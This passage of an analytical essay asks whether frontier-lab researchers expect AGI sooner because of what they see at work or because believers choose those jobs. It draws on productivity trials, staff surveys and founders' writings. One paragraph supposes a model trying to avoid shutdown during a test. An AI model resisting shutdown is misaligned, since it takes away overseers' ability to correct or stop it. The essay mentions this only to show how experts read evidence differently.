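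This supports the exposure explanation's main premise, that labs hold relevant evidence others lack. It supports the explanation itself less strongly, since the METR staff may have expected about this much acceleration before they saw the data. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even with access to it, researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together.

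Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its own trend line, which tracks its models on an index combining many benchmark scores. In the system card (a safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic reported that its recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where it placed the break in the trend. It could not tell whether the faster rate would last. By the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had results for several newer models and concluded that Mythos Preview had probably been a single jump, after which progress resumed at the old pace. An employee who shortened her timeline in April because of the faster rate would have had reason to lengthen it again by September, at least until she saw METR's estimate in November.

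Publication may not close the gap completely. That card also mentions two internal models that Anthropic has no plans to release. If staff learned something important from them, outsiders might never find out.

### Researchers who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and both publicly changed their views in 2023. Hinton, who left Google that May, told the *New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

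Hinton explained his reasons to *MIT Technology Review*. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while a large language model had at most about a trillion. Yet GPT-4 had far more knowledge than any one person, so he suspected it might have a better way of learning than the brain. He also pointed out that many copies of a digital model can learn different things and instantly share what they learn, which people can't do.

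Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he now thought human-level AI could be a few years or decades away. He had previously thought it was decades or even centuries away. He cited the unexpected abilities of systems such as ChatGPT as the reason for the change.

Selection can't explain these changes, because each happened within one person. Hinton and Bengio had both been prominent in AI for decades when they changed their minds, and neither did so to get a job at a lab. But their cases are weak evidence that *working at a lab* changes beliefs. Bengio was a professor in Montreal, and the systems he cited were public. Hinton worked at Google, but his argument about GPT-4 used a product that anyone could try. Their cases fit Daniel's position after publication better than Mara's before it. Both men also changed their timelines and their level of concern at about the same time,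 so it is hard to say how much of the concern came from the new timelines alone.

Academics who join labs sometimes change their minds before they move. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at Vanderbilt University who studies black holes, joined OpenAI in October 2025 after GPT-5 Pro reproduced a result from his own recent research. He isn't a machine learning researcher, and being impressed by a tool is different from expecting AGI soon. Still, a survey of OpenAI's new staff would count someone like him as having arrived with a high opinion of AI. That would look like selection, even though he had formed the opinion only months earlier in response to evidence.

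Counting stories like these can't show that exposure usually makes people expect AGI sooner, because people with nothing dramatic to report have little reason to speak up. The same is true of the public predictions that Grace compared.

### When AI feels more useful than it is

Daily use is the best-tested channel, and the results give reason for caution. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR with 16 software developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the equivalent of a coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, the leading tools at the time.

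| Who estimated the effect | Effect of allowing AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers, after the tasks | 20% less |
| Economics experts | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers' estimates were off by about 40 percentage points and barely improved after they had done the work. The machine learning experts, who included professionals from frontier labs, were no more accurate than the economists.

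Exposure could change researchers' beliefs without giving them good evidence. A lab employee might feel that AI tools make her twice as fast, conclude that AI is close to automating her job, and shorten her timeline. That feeling is weak evidence, because she would have been nearly as likely to have it if the tools were slowing her down.

The projects in the trial were large, mature and strict about quality, and the developers knew them extremely well, which left AI less room to help. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show that AI was useless elsewhere, or that later models would fail in the same setting.

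Later models did seem to help. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. But the experiment probably missed the largest gains. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than it had estimated, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how large the speed-up was.

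Developers could partly tell where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reported a pilot that avoided the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same assignment, which was to make a model-training script run faster. The experimenters randomly gave each person either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The pilot didn't measure the benefit of AI over no AI. The assignment also had a clear score to improve, and current models are especially strong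 at such work. Still, someone who switched to the newer model and felt much faster on a task like this would have been right.

### What lab staff report

Frontier labs collect impressions of this kind from their own employees. For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than with no AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about four times, with a wide spread. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model.

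Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that its author would radically shorten his timelines if the average fourfold productivity gain that respondents reported were real. He writes that, on a straightforward reading, Anthropic would do equally well without AI if every technical employee could work four hours in each real hour, but he doubts that the respondents meant this.

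Gains in speed can overstate how much value AI adds. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast, but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. AI makes some low-priority tasks so quick that people start doing them, which adds a lot of speed but not much value. Anthropic found that 8.6% of the tasks its staff gave its coding tool fixed small annoyances that they would normally have put off.

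In METR's survey, its own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any subgroup. METR tentatively suggests that they knew about the 2025 trial and lowered their answers because of it. If so, knowing how often people overestimate AI's help changes what they report about their own experience. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value.

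METR later assessed Mythos 5.1. In comments that Anthropic published in the September card, METR wrote that the earlier fourfold reports may have been too high, but that the newer model probably helped staff more than Mythos Preview had.

Some evidence comes from code records rather than impressions. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed changes to the public code of OpenAI's programming tool Codex and used AI models to estimate how long each change would take an experienced developer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor made changes estimated to take such a developer more than 24 hours.

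METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He used a standard economic formula in which a researcher's output is code^β × other work^(1−β), where β is the share of time originally spent coding. If β is one half and AI helps only with coding, output is multiplied by √8, or about 2.8.

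The weak point in Kwa's estimate is the amount of code, because developers in the 2025 trial appeared to write more lines when they could use AI. If AI-assisted code at Anthropic is 1.83 times as long for the same purpose, and AI helps less with the most important code, his estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. His central guess is about 2.5, and he notes that colleagues at METR disagree with him.

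Even an accurate figure for productivity wouldn't determine how much a timeline should move, because AI progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which overall progress rises with researchers' speed to the power 0.55, so a fourfold gain would make progress about 2.1 times as fast. But Anthropic estimated that its staff's reported gains less than doubled the overall pace of progress, and that doubling it would take gains roughly ten times larger. The same reports can therefore suggest quite different timelines, depending on how productivity is assumed to affect progress, and using AI all day doesn't teach researchers that relationship.

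In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company checked, the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or different. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Lab staff can correct such mistakes if someone follows up, but an excited employee who talks to friends in the first week will pass on the uncorrected version.

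### Hearing the arguments

Field tested the effect of arguments directly, in the same survey that found large differences between safety researchers and other experts. Respondents rated the nine statements, read a randomly assigned text for a few minutes, and then gave their ratings again. The texts were:

- an excerpt on the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook
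- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which warns mostly about other technologies
- part of *Situational Awareness*, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or existential risk, as a baseline.

Readers became slightly more likely to say that researchers should worry about catastrophic risks, and slightly less likely to call those risks overstated. The changes were too small to rule out chance. Readers also reacted much the same way to the *WIRED* article as to the warnings, which suggests that even the small shift may have had little to do with the arguments. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but agreeing that it was plausible didn't noticeably change their ratings.

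This counts against the simplest version of the idea that sceptics have never heard the case. The result is much weaker evidence about what happens at a lab. Only about 22 people per text continued past the reading, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes is also very different from spending a year talking with colleagues who can answer objections. One reader complained that the author had naively extrapolated from a graph. At a frontier lab, a colleague might have answered with results from last month's training run showing that the extrapolation had held.

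Who makes an argument may also affect whether it persuades researchers. Field cites about 100 interviews that Vael Gates conducted with AI researchers in 2022, which found that the researchers preferred technical material written by other machine learning researchers. Colleagues at a lab are machine learning researchers too, which makes them more likely to change people's minds but doesn't make their arguments any better.

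### Similar experience, opposite views

Yann LeCun is the obvious counterexample. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, and was a senior AI scientist at Meta for more than a decade before leaving to start a company. Field cites him as putting the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero. LeCun argues that language models trained mainly on text don't understand the physical world and can't plan well, so human-level AI will need different designs. He also thinks that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build AI with safe objectives.

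LeCun's choice of research is a poor defence of the exposure explanation. His own work in recent years was on alternatives to large language models, so he may have spent less time than others watching them improve. But Hinton and Bengio weren't training frontier language models either, and they changed their minds. All three had decades of experience and could try the same public systems in 2023.

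One exception doesn't refute a claim about averages, and these three famous men aren't a representative sample. But the case shows that the effect of exposure depends on what a person already thinks AI would need. In the worked example, Mara and Daniel agreed that the result was three times as likely if AGI was near. Someone who thinks language models are a dead end might consider a brilliant essay by a language model equally likely whether AGI is 5 years away or 50. For him the ratio is one, so the essay should leave his estimate at 20%.

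Field found two clusters of opinion among experts. Some see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that people can always turn them off. Others see advanced AI as an agent that may develop drives for self-preservation and control. If a model tries to avoid being shut down during a test, the first group could see a software bug and the second an early warning. The same year at a lab could therefore raise one employee's risk estimate and leave another's unchanged, depending on what each believed before starting.

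## The case that believers choose these jobs

The beliefs employees held before they started may be enough to explain much of the gap in views between frontier lab staff and other researchers. People who expect AGI soon may be more likely to apply to a frontier lab, get an offer, stay and speak in public. Each step can widen the gap even if nobody learns anything from working at a lab.

### A worked example

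Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers. Of these, 20% expect AGI in 10 years, 50% in 25 years and 30% in 50 years, which makes the mean 29.5 years. They join a frontier lab at rates of 10%, 3% and 0.5% respectively. The lab gets 20 people from the first group, 15 from the second and an average of 1.5 from the third. The recruits' mean is:

(20 × 10 + 15 × 25 + 1.5 × 50) ÷ 36.5 = 17.8 years

The mean among everyone who did not join the lab is 29.9 years, only slightly above the original mean. A survey would show a gap of 12 years between the lab and the rest of the field, even though nobody had changed their mind. The medians would be further apart, at 10 years in the lab and 25 outside it.

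The mean forecast among researchers outside the lab barely changes because the lab hires so few of them. If it hired ten times as many people at the same relative rates, it would hire everyone who expected AGI in 10 years, and the mean among the rest would rise to about 36 years.

The size of the gap depends on how strongly beliefs affect who joins. In the example, people with the shortest timelines are 20 times as likely to join as people with the longest. If the rates were 4%, 3% and 2%, the recruits' mean would be 26 years, and the gap would shrink to less than four years. The example shows that selection could produce a large gap, but we can't tell from it whether selection has done so, because the real rates are unknown.

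To join, a person has to apply and get an offer, and selection continues after that. The next table splits the original joining rates into rates for applying and for getting an offer, and adds invented rates for staying and for speaking in public.

| | Expect AGI in 10 years | In 25 years | In 50 years | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 200 | 500 | 300 | 29.5 years |
| Apply to the lab | 40 | 50 | 10 | 21.5 years |
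| Join the lab | 20 | 15 | 1.5 | 17.8 years |
| Still there a few years later | 18 | 12 | 1 | 17.1 years |
| Speak in public about timelines | 9 | 3 | 0 | 13.8 years |

Someone who heard only from the lab's most vocal staff would think its people expected AGI in about 14 years, less than half the mean estimate for the whole field.

### Who applies and whom labs hire

Scientists sort themselves into jobs by what they want from work. Roach and Sauermann (2022), in *Can Early-Stage Startups Hire Talented Scientists and Engineers?*, followed 2,394 science and engineering PhDs from graduate school into their first industry jobs. They asked about career preferences before the students had an employer, so the job couldn't have caused the answers. Students applied to startups largely because they had already wanted to work at one, and the startups then picked the most able applicants. Startup employees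 earned about 17% less than their peers at established firms, which suggests that many cared a lot about the kind of work they did.

A preference for working at startups is different from a belief about AI, and most recruits don't have to take a pay cut to join a frontier lab. High pay could make belief matter less in who joins, because it attracts people who would do the same work for any company that paid as well.

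At Anthropic, a candidate's beliefs may also affect whether they get an offer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that all candidates have a culture interview, which includes a question about putting the company's mission ahead of its future share price. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. A candidate who thinks the dangers are imaginary would probably find that harder to answer well than one who worries about them. But the question is more about safety than timelines, and candidates can rehearse an answer. A source told Axios that chief executive Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, so he may doubt that the interview keeps out people who come mainly for the money.

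Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Some participants at labs mentioned that "deep believers" often join from academia. The seven current lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, while the nine academics more often saw major obstacles. The team found many participants through papers and workshops on related topics, so these academics had probably thought about the subject more than most professors have.

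Remarks about colleagues are weaker evidence than a record of who moved and what they believed at the time. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to an interview, and ten of those came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Selection also isn't complete. One lab researcher said that even colleagues who don't believe in AGI discuss these scenarios at work.

Attending a lecture takes much less commitment than changing jobs, but the people who choose to attend can still differ sharply in their views from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer for the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range, compared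 with a median of 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. After about an hour of talk, discussion and questions, the audience's mean estimate had risen by only about six percentage points.

Self-selection doesn't account for all of the roughly 45-point difference. The audience was mostly not AI researchers, answered more than two years later, and was asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. But the difference is also large when the wording is identical. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

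The talk affected newcomers most. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, 60% raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. If lab recruits resemble the experts, they may learn little more about the arguments for AI risk on the job, because they heard them before they applied.

### Who stays and who speaks

Four of the people Field and colleagues interviewed had left frontier labs. Their views on the path to automated AI research were mixed, unlike those of current staff. Doubters may be more likely to leave, or people may become less certain once they no longer spend their days with believers. With only four people, the difference could also be chance.

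The public then hears from only some of those who stay. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why predictions of early dates are more likely to reach the public. One is that people tend to state beliefs they think others don't share, which may be why "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work".

Predictions that human-level AI will arrive late can go unrecorded. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it. The others will describe a world without it, and nobody will record that as a prediction. People who collect predictions can make the problem worse. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The collection that Grace used includes Kurzweil's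 "yes" as a prediction but not Kapor's "no".

AI Impacts estimates that these effects make median predicted dates too early by less than a decade. The effects should be smaller in surveys, because answering takes little effort and people mostly decide whether to take part before they see the questions.

Selective speech can also hide a gap if it affects both groups. Suppose the researchers outside the lab in the worked example speak in public at the same rates as lab staff: half of those who expect AGI in 10 years, a quarter of those who expect it in 25 and none of the rest. The outside speakers' mean would be 18.6 years, only about five years later than the lab speakers' mean, although the full groups differ by almost 13 years. AI Impacts (2015) found that AI researchers in Alexander Kruel's interviews gave a median date 11 years later than AI researchers who made public statements. Among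 AGI researchers, the interview median was two years earlier than the public one. The public record before 2015 may therefore have left out many AI researchers with late dates, making AI and AGI researchers look more alike than they were.

### A bias of decades

AI Impacts argues that selection makes experts' predicted dates for human-level AI too early. A person's prediction depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism or their understanding of the history of technology. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, and the most optimistic AI researchers are more likely to specialise in AGI. Experts are therefore likely to predict earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if they knew as much about AI.

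Selection can bias a group's average forecast even if no individual forecaster is biased. Suppose everyone makes an honest estimate of when AGI will arrive, with some random error. Those whose errors make AGI look close are more likely to join, so the members' average will be too early. Grace noted in 2015 that everyone involved can be reasonable and equally well informed.

AI Impacts estimates a bias of up to two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and a bias of several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. The second estimate is very weak because it compares AI researchers' median of 2051 with a median of 2101 among just six people outside the field. AI Impacts also cites a Future of Humanity Institute survey in which computer scientists and other academics gave fairly similar answers, which is hard to reconcile with a difference of several decades.

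Six futurists in the same data gave a median date of 2031, two years earlier than the AGI researchers. People can evidently come to expect early dates without working on AGI, as we would expect if believers choose these jobs, but six people are too few to establish much.

Selection distorts an overall average only when the selected group is overcounted. If all 1,000 researchers in the worked example answer a survey, the mean is 29.5 years wherever they work. If the organisers survey equal numbers from inside and outside the lab, the mean falls to 23.9 years, because lab staff make up half the sample but less than 4% of the field. AI Impacts found that 80% of the surveys in its records targeted AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those targeted AGI researchers. AGI researchers also made 13 of the 41 public predictions since 2000, although AGI was a small subfield.

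Progress since then has made a bias of this size look much less likely. If the AGI researchers' median of 2033 was two decades too early, the right date was in the 2050s. But Kestin and Soares point out that AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters expected. 80,000 Hours lists "most right recently" among the strengths of AI company leaders' forecasts, and selection bias among the weaknesses.

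Even if selection caused the entire gap between the groups, it could have made the AGI researchers' forecasts more accurate. If AGI arrives around 2033, their median will have been about right, the other AI researchers' median will have been 18 years too late, and the outsiders' nearly 70 years too late. AI Impacts expected most of the error to lie with the selected group because it was so much smaller than the group left behind. In the worked example, the lab's recruits are almost 12 years from the field's mean, while everyone else is less than half a year from it, but that mean may itself be wrong.

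### Selection among arguments

Selection also affects which arguments circulate in a community. Some people who think AI is dangerous will spend years finding and improving arguments for that view. Someone who hears the case and thinks it is nonsense will usually work on something else rather than spend a career writing the rebuttal. The best sceptical arguments may therefore never be published. A newcomer who fairly compares what each side has written could find the believers more convincing even if they are wrong.

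*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes a model of this process by the economist Philip Trammell. People hear the case for an unusual claim in rounds. After each round, those who aren't convinced stop listening, and the rest hear more. How convincing a round seems depends on its real strength plus random error.

Suppose the argument has five rounds, and 70% of the listeners in each round accept it and go on to the next. Out of 1,000 people, 240 hear the fifth round and 168 accept it. Believers are then 70% of the people who have heard the whole case, but only 17% of those who started. Each sceptic also rejected a round that most listeners accepted, so believers can easily dismiss every objection as a simple mistake.

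This process can make a false claim look well supported, but it doesn't show that any particular claim is false, since true claims attract many supporting arguments too. A commenter called Raemon replied to Noosphere89 that he had held back from accepting the case for AI risk because clever people might have talked him into it. Over four years he read critics' replies, and he became more confident in the case when many of them didn't seem to understand or address its main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies are some evidence for the claim, but thought the filter was strong enough to limit how much anyone could learn from the arguments. Machine learning researchers vastly outnumber people who work on AI risk, so many people could write good rebuttals, though perhaps few want to.

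Universities may filter arguments in the opposite direction. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that people who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, risk ridicule in academia. Another doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all. A professor could therefore often hear objections to short timelines but rarely hear a careful argument for them.

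Filtered arguments can still change people's minds. An engineer who expects AGI in 25 years might join a lab, hear mostly good arguments for short timelines, and sincerely change her estimate to 10. Exposure changed her belief, but earlier selection had helped determine which arguments she heard. A study that recorded her views before and after she joined would correctly find that the job had changed them, but it wouldn't show whether she had learned something true.

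### Sceptics choose their jobs too

The worked example treats researchers outside the lab as a neutral baseline, but they also chose where to work. Someone who thinks today's methods will soon stall has little reason to spend years scaling them up, and a university may offer more freedom to look for alternatives. The gap between the two groups could then come partly from doubters choosing academia and only partly from believers choosing labs.

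Academics also choose their jobs for reasons unrelated to AGI. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) surveyed more than 400 PhD students to examine how well a desire for independence, publication and peer recognition predicts a preference for academic or industrial careers. Sorting by these tastes produces a gap between academic and industry timelines only if the tastes are correlated with timelines, and a student who wants to be a professor for the independence may still expect AGI in five years.

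Groups free of selection effects are hard to find. 80,000 Hours notes that users of the forecasting site Metaculus seem unusually interested in AI, and that the forecasting group Samotsvety is also selected for that interest. Superforecasters avoid this problem to some extent, but they qualified by predicting near-term events and may not be as good at judging a technology with no close precedent.

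### When the believers are right

Selection explains why people with short timelines work at the same companies, but not why they had short timelines in the first place. Some may be optimists by temperament. Others may have noticed early on that larger models made steadily smaller errors, concluded that scaling would go a long way, and joined a company that planned to build larger models. Both groups would have expected AGI soon before they were hired, but only the second would have had a good reason.

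If AGI in the worked example arrives after 12 years, the recruits' mean of 17.8 years will be wrong by about six years and the whole field's mean by 17.5. The lab's recruits will have forecast better than the field, although working there taught them nothing. If AGI takes 40 years, the recruits' mean will be wrong by about 22 years and the field's by about half that. Selection is equally strong in both cases, so we can't tell from its strength whose timeline is better.

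### What selection predicts about safety work

Short timelines give people a reason to work on AI, but not necessarily on making it safe. Someone who expects AGI in five years and thinks it will be harmless might enjoy capabilities work and see little point in a safety job, while someone who expects it in 30 years and thinks it has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe might choose safety work anyway. If people choose safety jobs because of their beliefs, safety researchers should differ from other researchers more in their risk estimates than in their timelines. Their timelines should still be somewhat shorter, because a danger 50 years away seems less urgent.

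Field's survey comparing safety researchers with academics allows a rough check. The table also shows each difference in average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much all respondents' ratings varied.

| Statement | Difference between safety researchers and academics | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.70 | 1.4 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.64 | 1.2 |
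| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.32 | 1.0 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 1.17 | 1.0 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 0.76 | 0.7 |

The two largest differences concern danger, and the two statements closest to timelines come next, as the selection explanation predicts. The last statement fits less well, although academics agreed with it fairly strongly, which left less room for a difference. None of the statements involved giving a date. Only about seven safety researchers rated them, so the order could easily be different in a larger sample.

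Exposure could produce the same pattern, since people in safety jobs spend their days reading about what might go wrong. But most of the safety researchers in the survey came through a summer fellowship, and many had probably not been in the field long. If so, their worry more likely led them to the work than resulted from it, though some of it may have come from what they read before they applied.

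## What the founders of frontier labs believed, and whom they hired

The founders of several frontier labs wrote down their views on AGI before they had a large model to learn from. Their forecasts, blog posts and emails are the most direct evidence that some people already believed in AGI when they started this work, but they are much weaker evidence about the thousands of people the labs have hired since.

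### Shane Legg and DeepMind

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and wrote that he had been predicting that year for ten years. His mean estimate was 2028, and he was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

Legg based this on trends in computer hardware and on neuroscience rather than on any AI system of the time. He extended a 50-year trend in the speed of the fastest supercomputers and concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle, so the remaining problem was finding the right algorithms. He thought neuroscientists already had a good idea of how the brain learns from rewards, and that the cortex was the hard part. He guessed that new kinds of neural network would be able to do what the cortex does within ten years.

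In the comments, Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, asked how Legg could be so confident when people with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg replied that the very few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI had roughly similar estimates, but conceded this was "quite likely a selection bias". He added that most AGI researchers he knew left the subject out of their papers for fear that other academics would think they were cranks.

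Legg also thought early on that AGI could be dangerous. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, describes a talk Legg gave in London in October 2009, which ended with a nightmare scenario for the early 2020s. In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

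About sixteen years after the blog post, his predicted date had barely changed. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that by "minimal AGI" he means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would include achievements like new scientific theories, three to six years later. If full AGI is closer to what he meant in 2009, his forecast is now a few years later than it was.

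Legg is probably the clearest case of selection. He made his forecast before DeepMind existed, so nothing he saw there can have caused it. He could have kept his date steady while paying attention to the evidence, because someone who expects fast progress and then sees it has little reason to change his forecast.

### OpenAI's founders

Before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He argued that a machine pursuing almost any goal could use resources that people need. But he found it hard to have a strong opinion on whether such machines were ten or a hundred years away.

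Altman recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on AI risk, so his concern probably came at least partly from reading arguments. He didn't always sound solemn about it. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) quotes him telling a conference that AI would probably end the world, but there would be great companies in the meantime.

Many of the founders' private messages became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's own blog posts. In the earliest message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, from May 2015, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed a lab that would create the first general AI, with safety as a "first-class requirement".

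The emails also show that Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who led its research, changed his mind about how much hardware mattered. In February 2016, he wrote that nobody could build human-level AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and that large computer clusters were useful but less important. By July 2017, he thought the earliest ideas about neural networks had been right all along and had only needed modern hardware. He wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might have a real chance of producing AGI, given the right algorithm, and that finding the algorithm would take another two to four years.

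Selection can't explain Sutskever's change of view, just as it can't explain Hinton's or Bengio's. Between his earlier and later views, engineers had learned to run a single experiment on hundreds of processors at once, and OpenAI's program for the video game *Dota 2* was improving as it got more computing power. Sutskever also cited recent work at Google and Facebook, so only part of the evidence that moved him was private. He also had a motive to stress hardware, because he was asking to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. Some of his forecasts were far too early, such as his expectation that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years.

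OpenAI's staff seem to have had a similar experience in April 2018. Shivon Zilis, then Musk's liaison to OpenAI, reported after a conversation with Altman that the *Dota* program's sharp improvement was apparently making people there worry that AGI was closer than they had thought. Her report is second-hand and gives no numbers, but she wrote it at the time, so it is better evidence of exposure than a recollection from years later. The people she described had chosen to join a company that was trying to build AGI, so selection and exposure had probably both affected them.

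That same month, OpenAI published its charter, which called the timeline to AGI uncertain and expressed concern about a race that left no time for safety. The company promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped this promise from the principles it published in April 2026, and gave AGI less emphasis. People who joined after that therefore applied to a company with different stated beliefs.

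Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. His aim in starting the company seems to predate what he saw during his years of work on large models at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes notes from a call in September 2017, before OpenAI had released its first GPT language model. On that call, he suggested that the mission could be to "minimize ex [existential] risk by building friendly AGI".

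### Anthropic's founders

Dario Amodei and his co-founders had already trained some of the world's largest language models when they left OpenAI, so exposure could account for some of what they believed when they started Anthropic. Amodei traces his belief in scaling to much smaller systems. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he recalls joining the Chinese company Baidu in late 2014 to work on speech recognition. He was new to the field and tried making the neural networks bigger and giving them more data, and they kept getting better.

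At first Amodei thought the gains from scaling might be a quirk of speech recognition, and that the experts who said the field needed new algorithms were probably right. The results of GPT-1, which he dates to 2017, convinced him that scaling would work for language too. Researchers could train the models of that period on eight graphics processors or fewer, so many academics could have run similar experiments. Evidence from working on models changed Amodei's mind, but most academics didn't reach the same conclusion, which suggests that people's prior views affected how they interpreted the results. Amodei was also looking back after a decade in which scaling had made him famous, so his account may be neater than what happened.

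According to The Decoder, Dario Amodei says GPT-2 and GPT-3 began as a by-product of safety research. He and his future Anthropic co-founders wanted to control language models by training them on human feedback, but the method didn't work on GPT-1, so they built a larger model.

Fortune (2023) quotes Dario Amodei saying that, after GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group within OpenAI believed "even more so than most people there" that more computing power would keep improving models, almost without end, and that scaling alone was not enough. In Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei says that seven people left OpenAI together to make a "focused research bet" with a small group who shared a vision of AI research and safety. Dario describes the bet as "scaling plus safety".

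Their risk estimates may have been less extreme than their commitment suggests. Dario Amodei said in the same interview that the argument that AI threatens humanity had many steps and seemed "at least potentially legitimate". Altman had described the threat much more strongly in 2015.

The founders have since explained the split in other ways. Business Today (2026) reports that Dario Amodei asked why anyone would argue with people whose vision they don't share and whom they don't trust. Daniela Amodei told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the founders were running towards something rather than away. Both were by then leading a direct competitor of OpenAI, so neither account is neutral. But if the founders were more convinced than their colleagues about both scaling and safety, their departure made those beliefs rarer at OpenAI and nearly universal at the new company.

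### How the labs recruited

OpenAI's founders used their beliefs to recruit. *OpenAI Email Archives* shows that Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted the launch announcement in November 2015 to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent. In his draft, he admitted that the pay was low compared with other offers and hoped that the goal would matter more to the best people in the field. Fortune (2026) found a similar message in OpenAI's first mission statement to the tax authorities, in which OpenAI said it wanted to help the world build safe AI.

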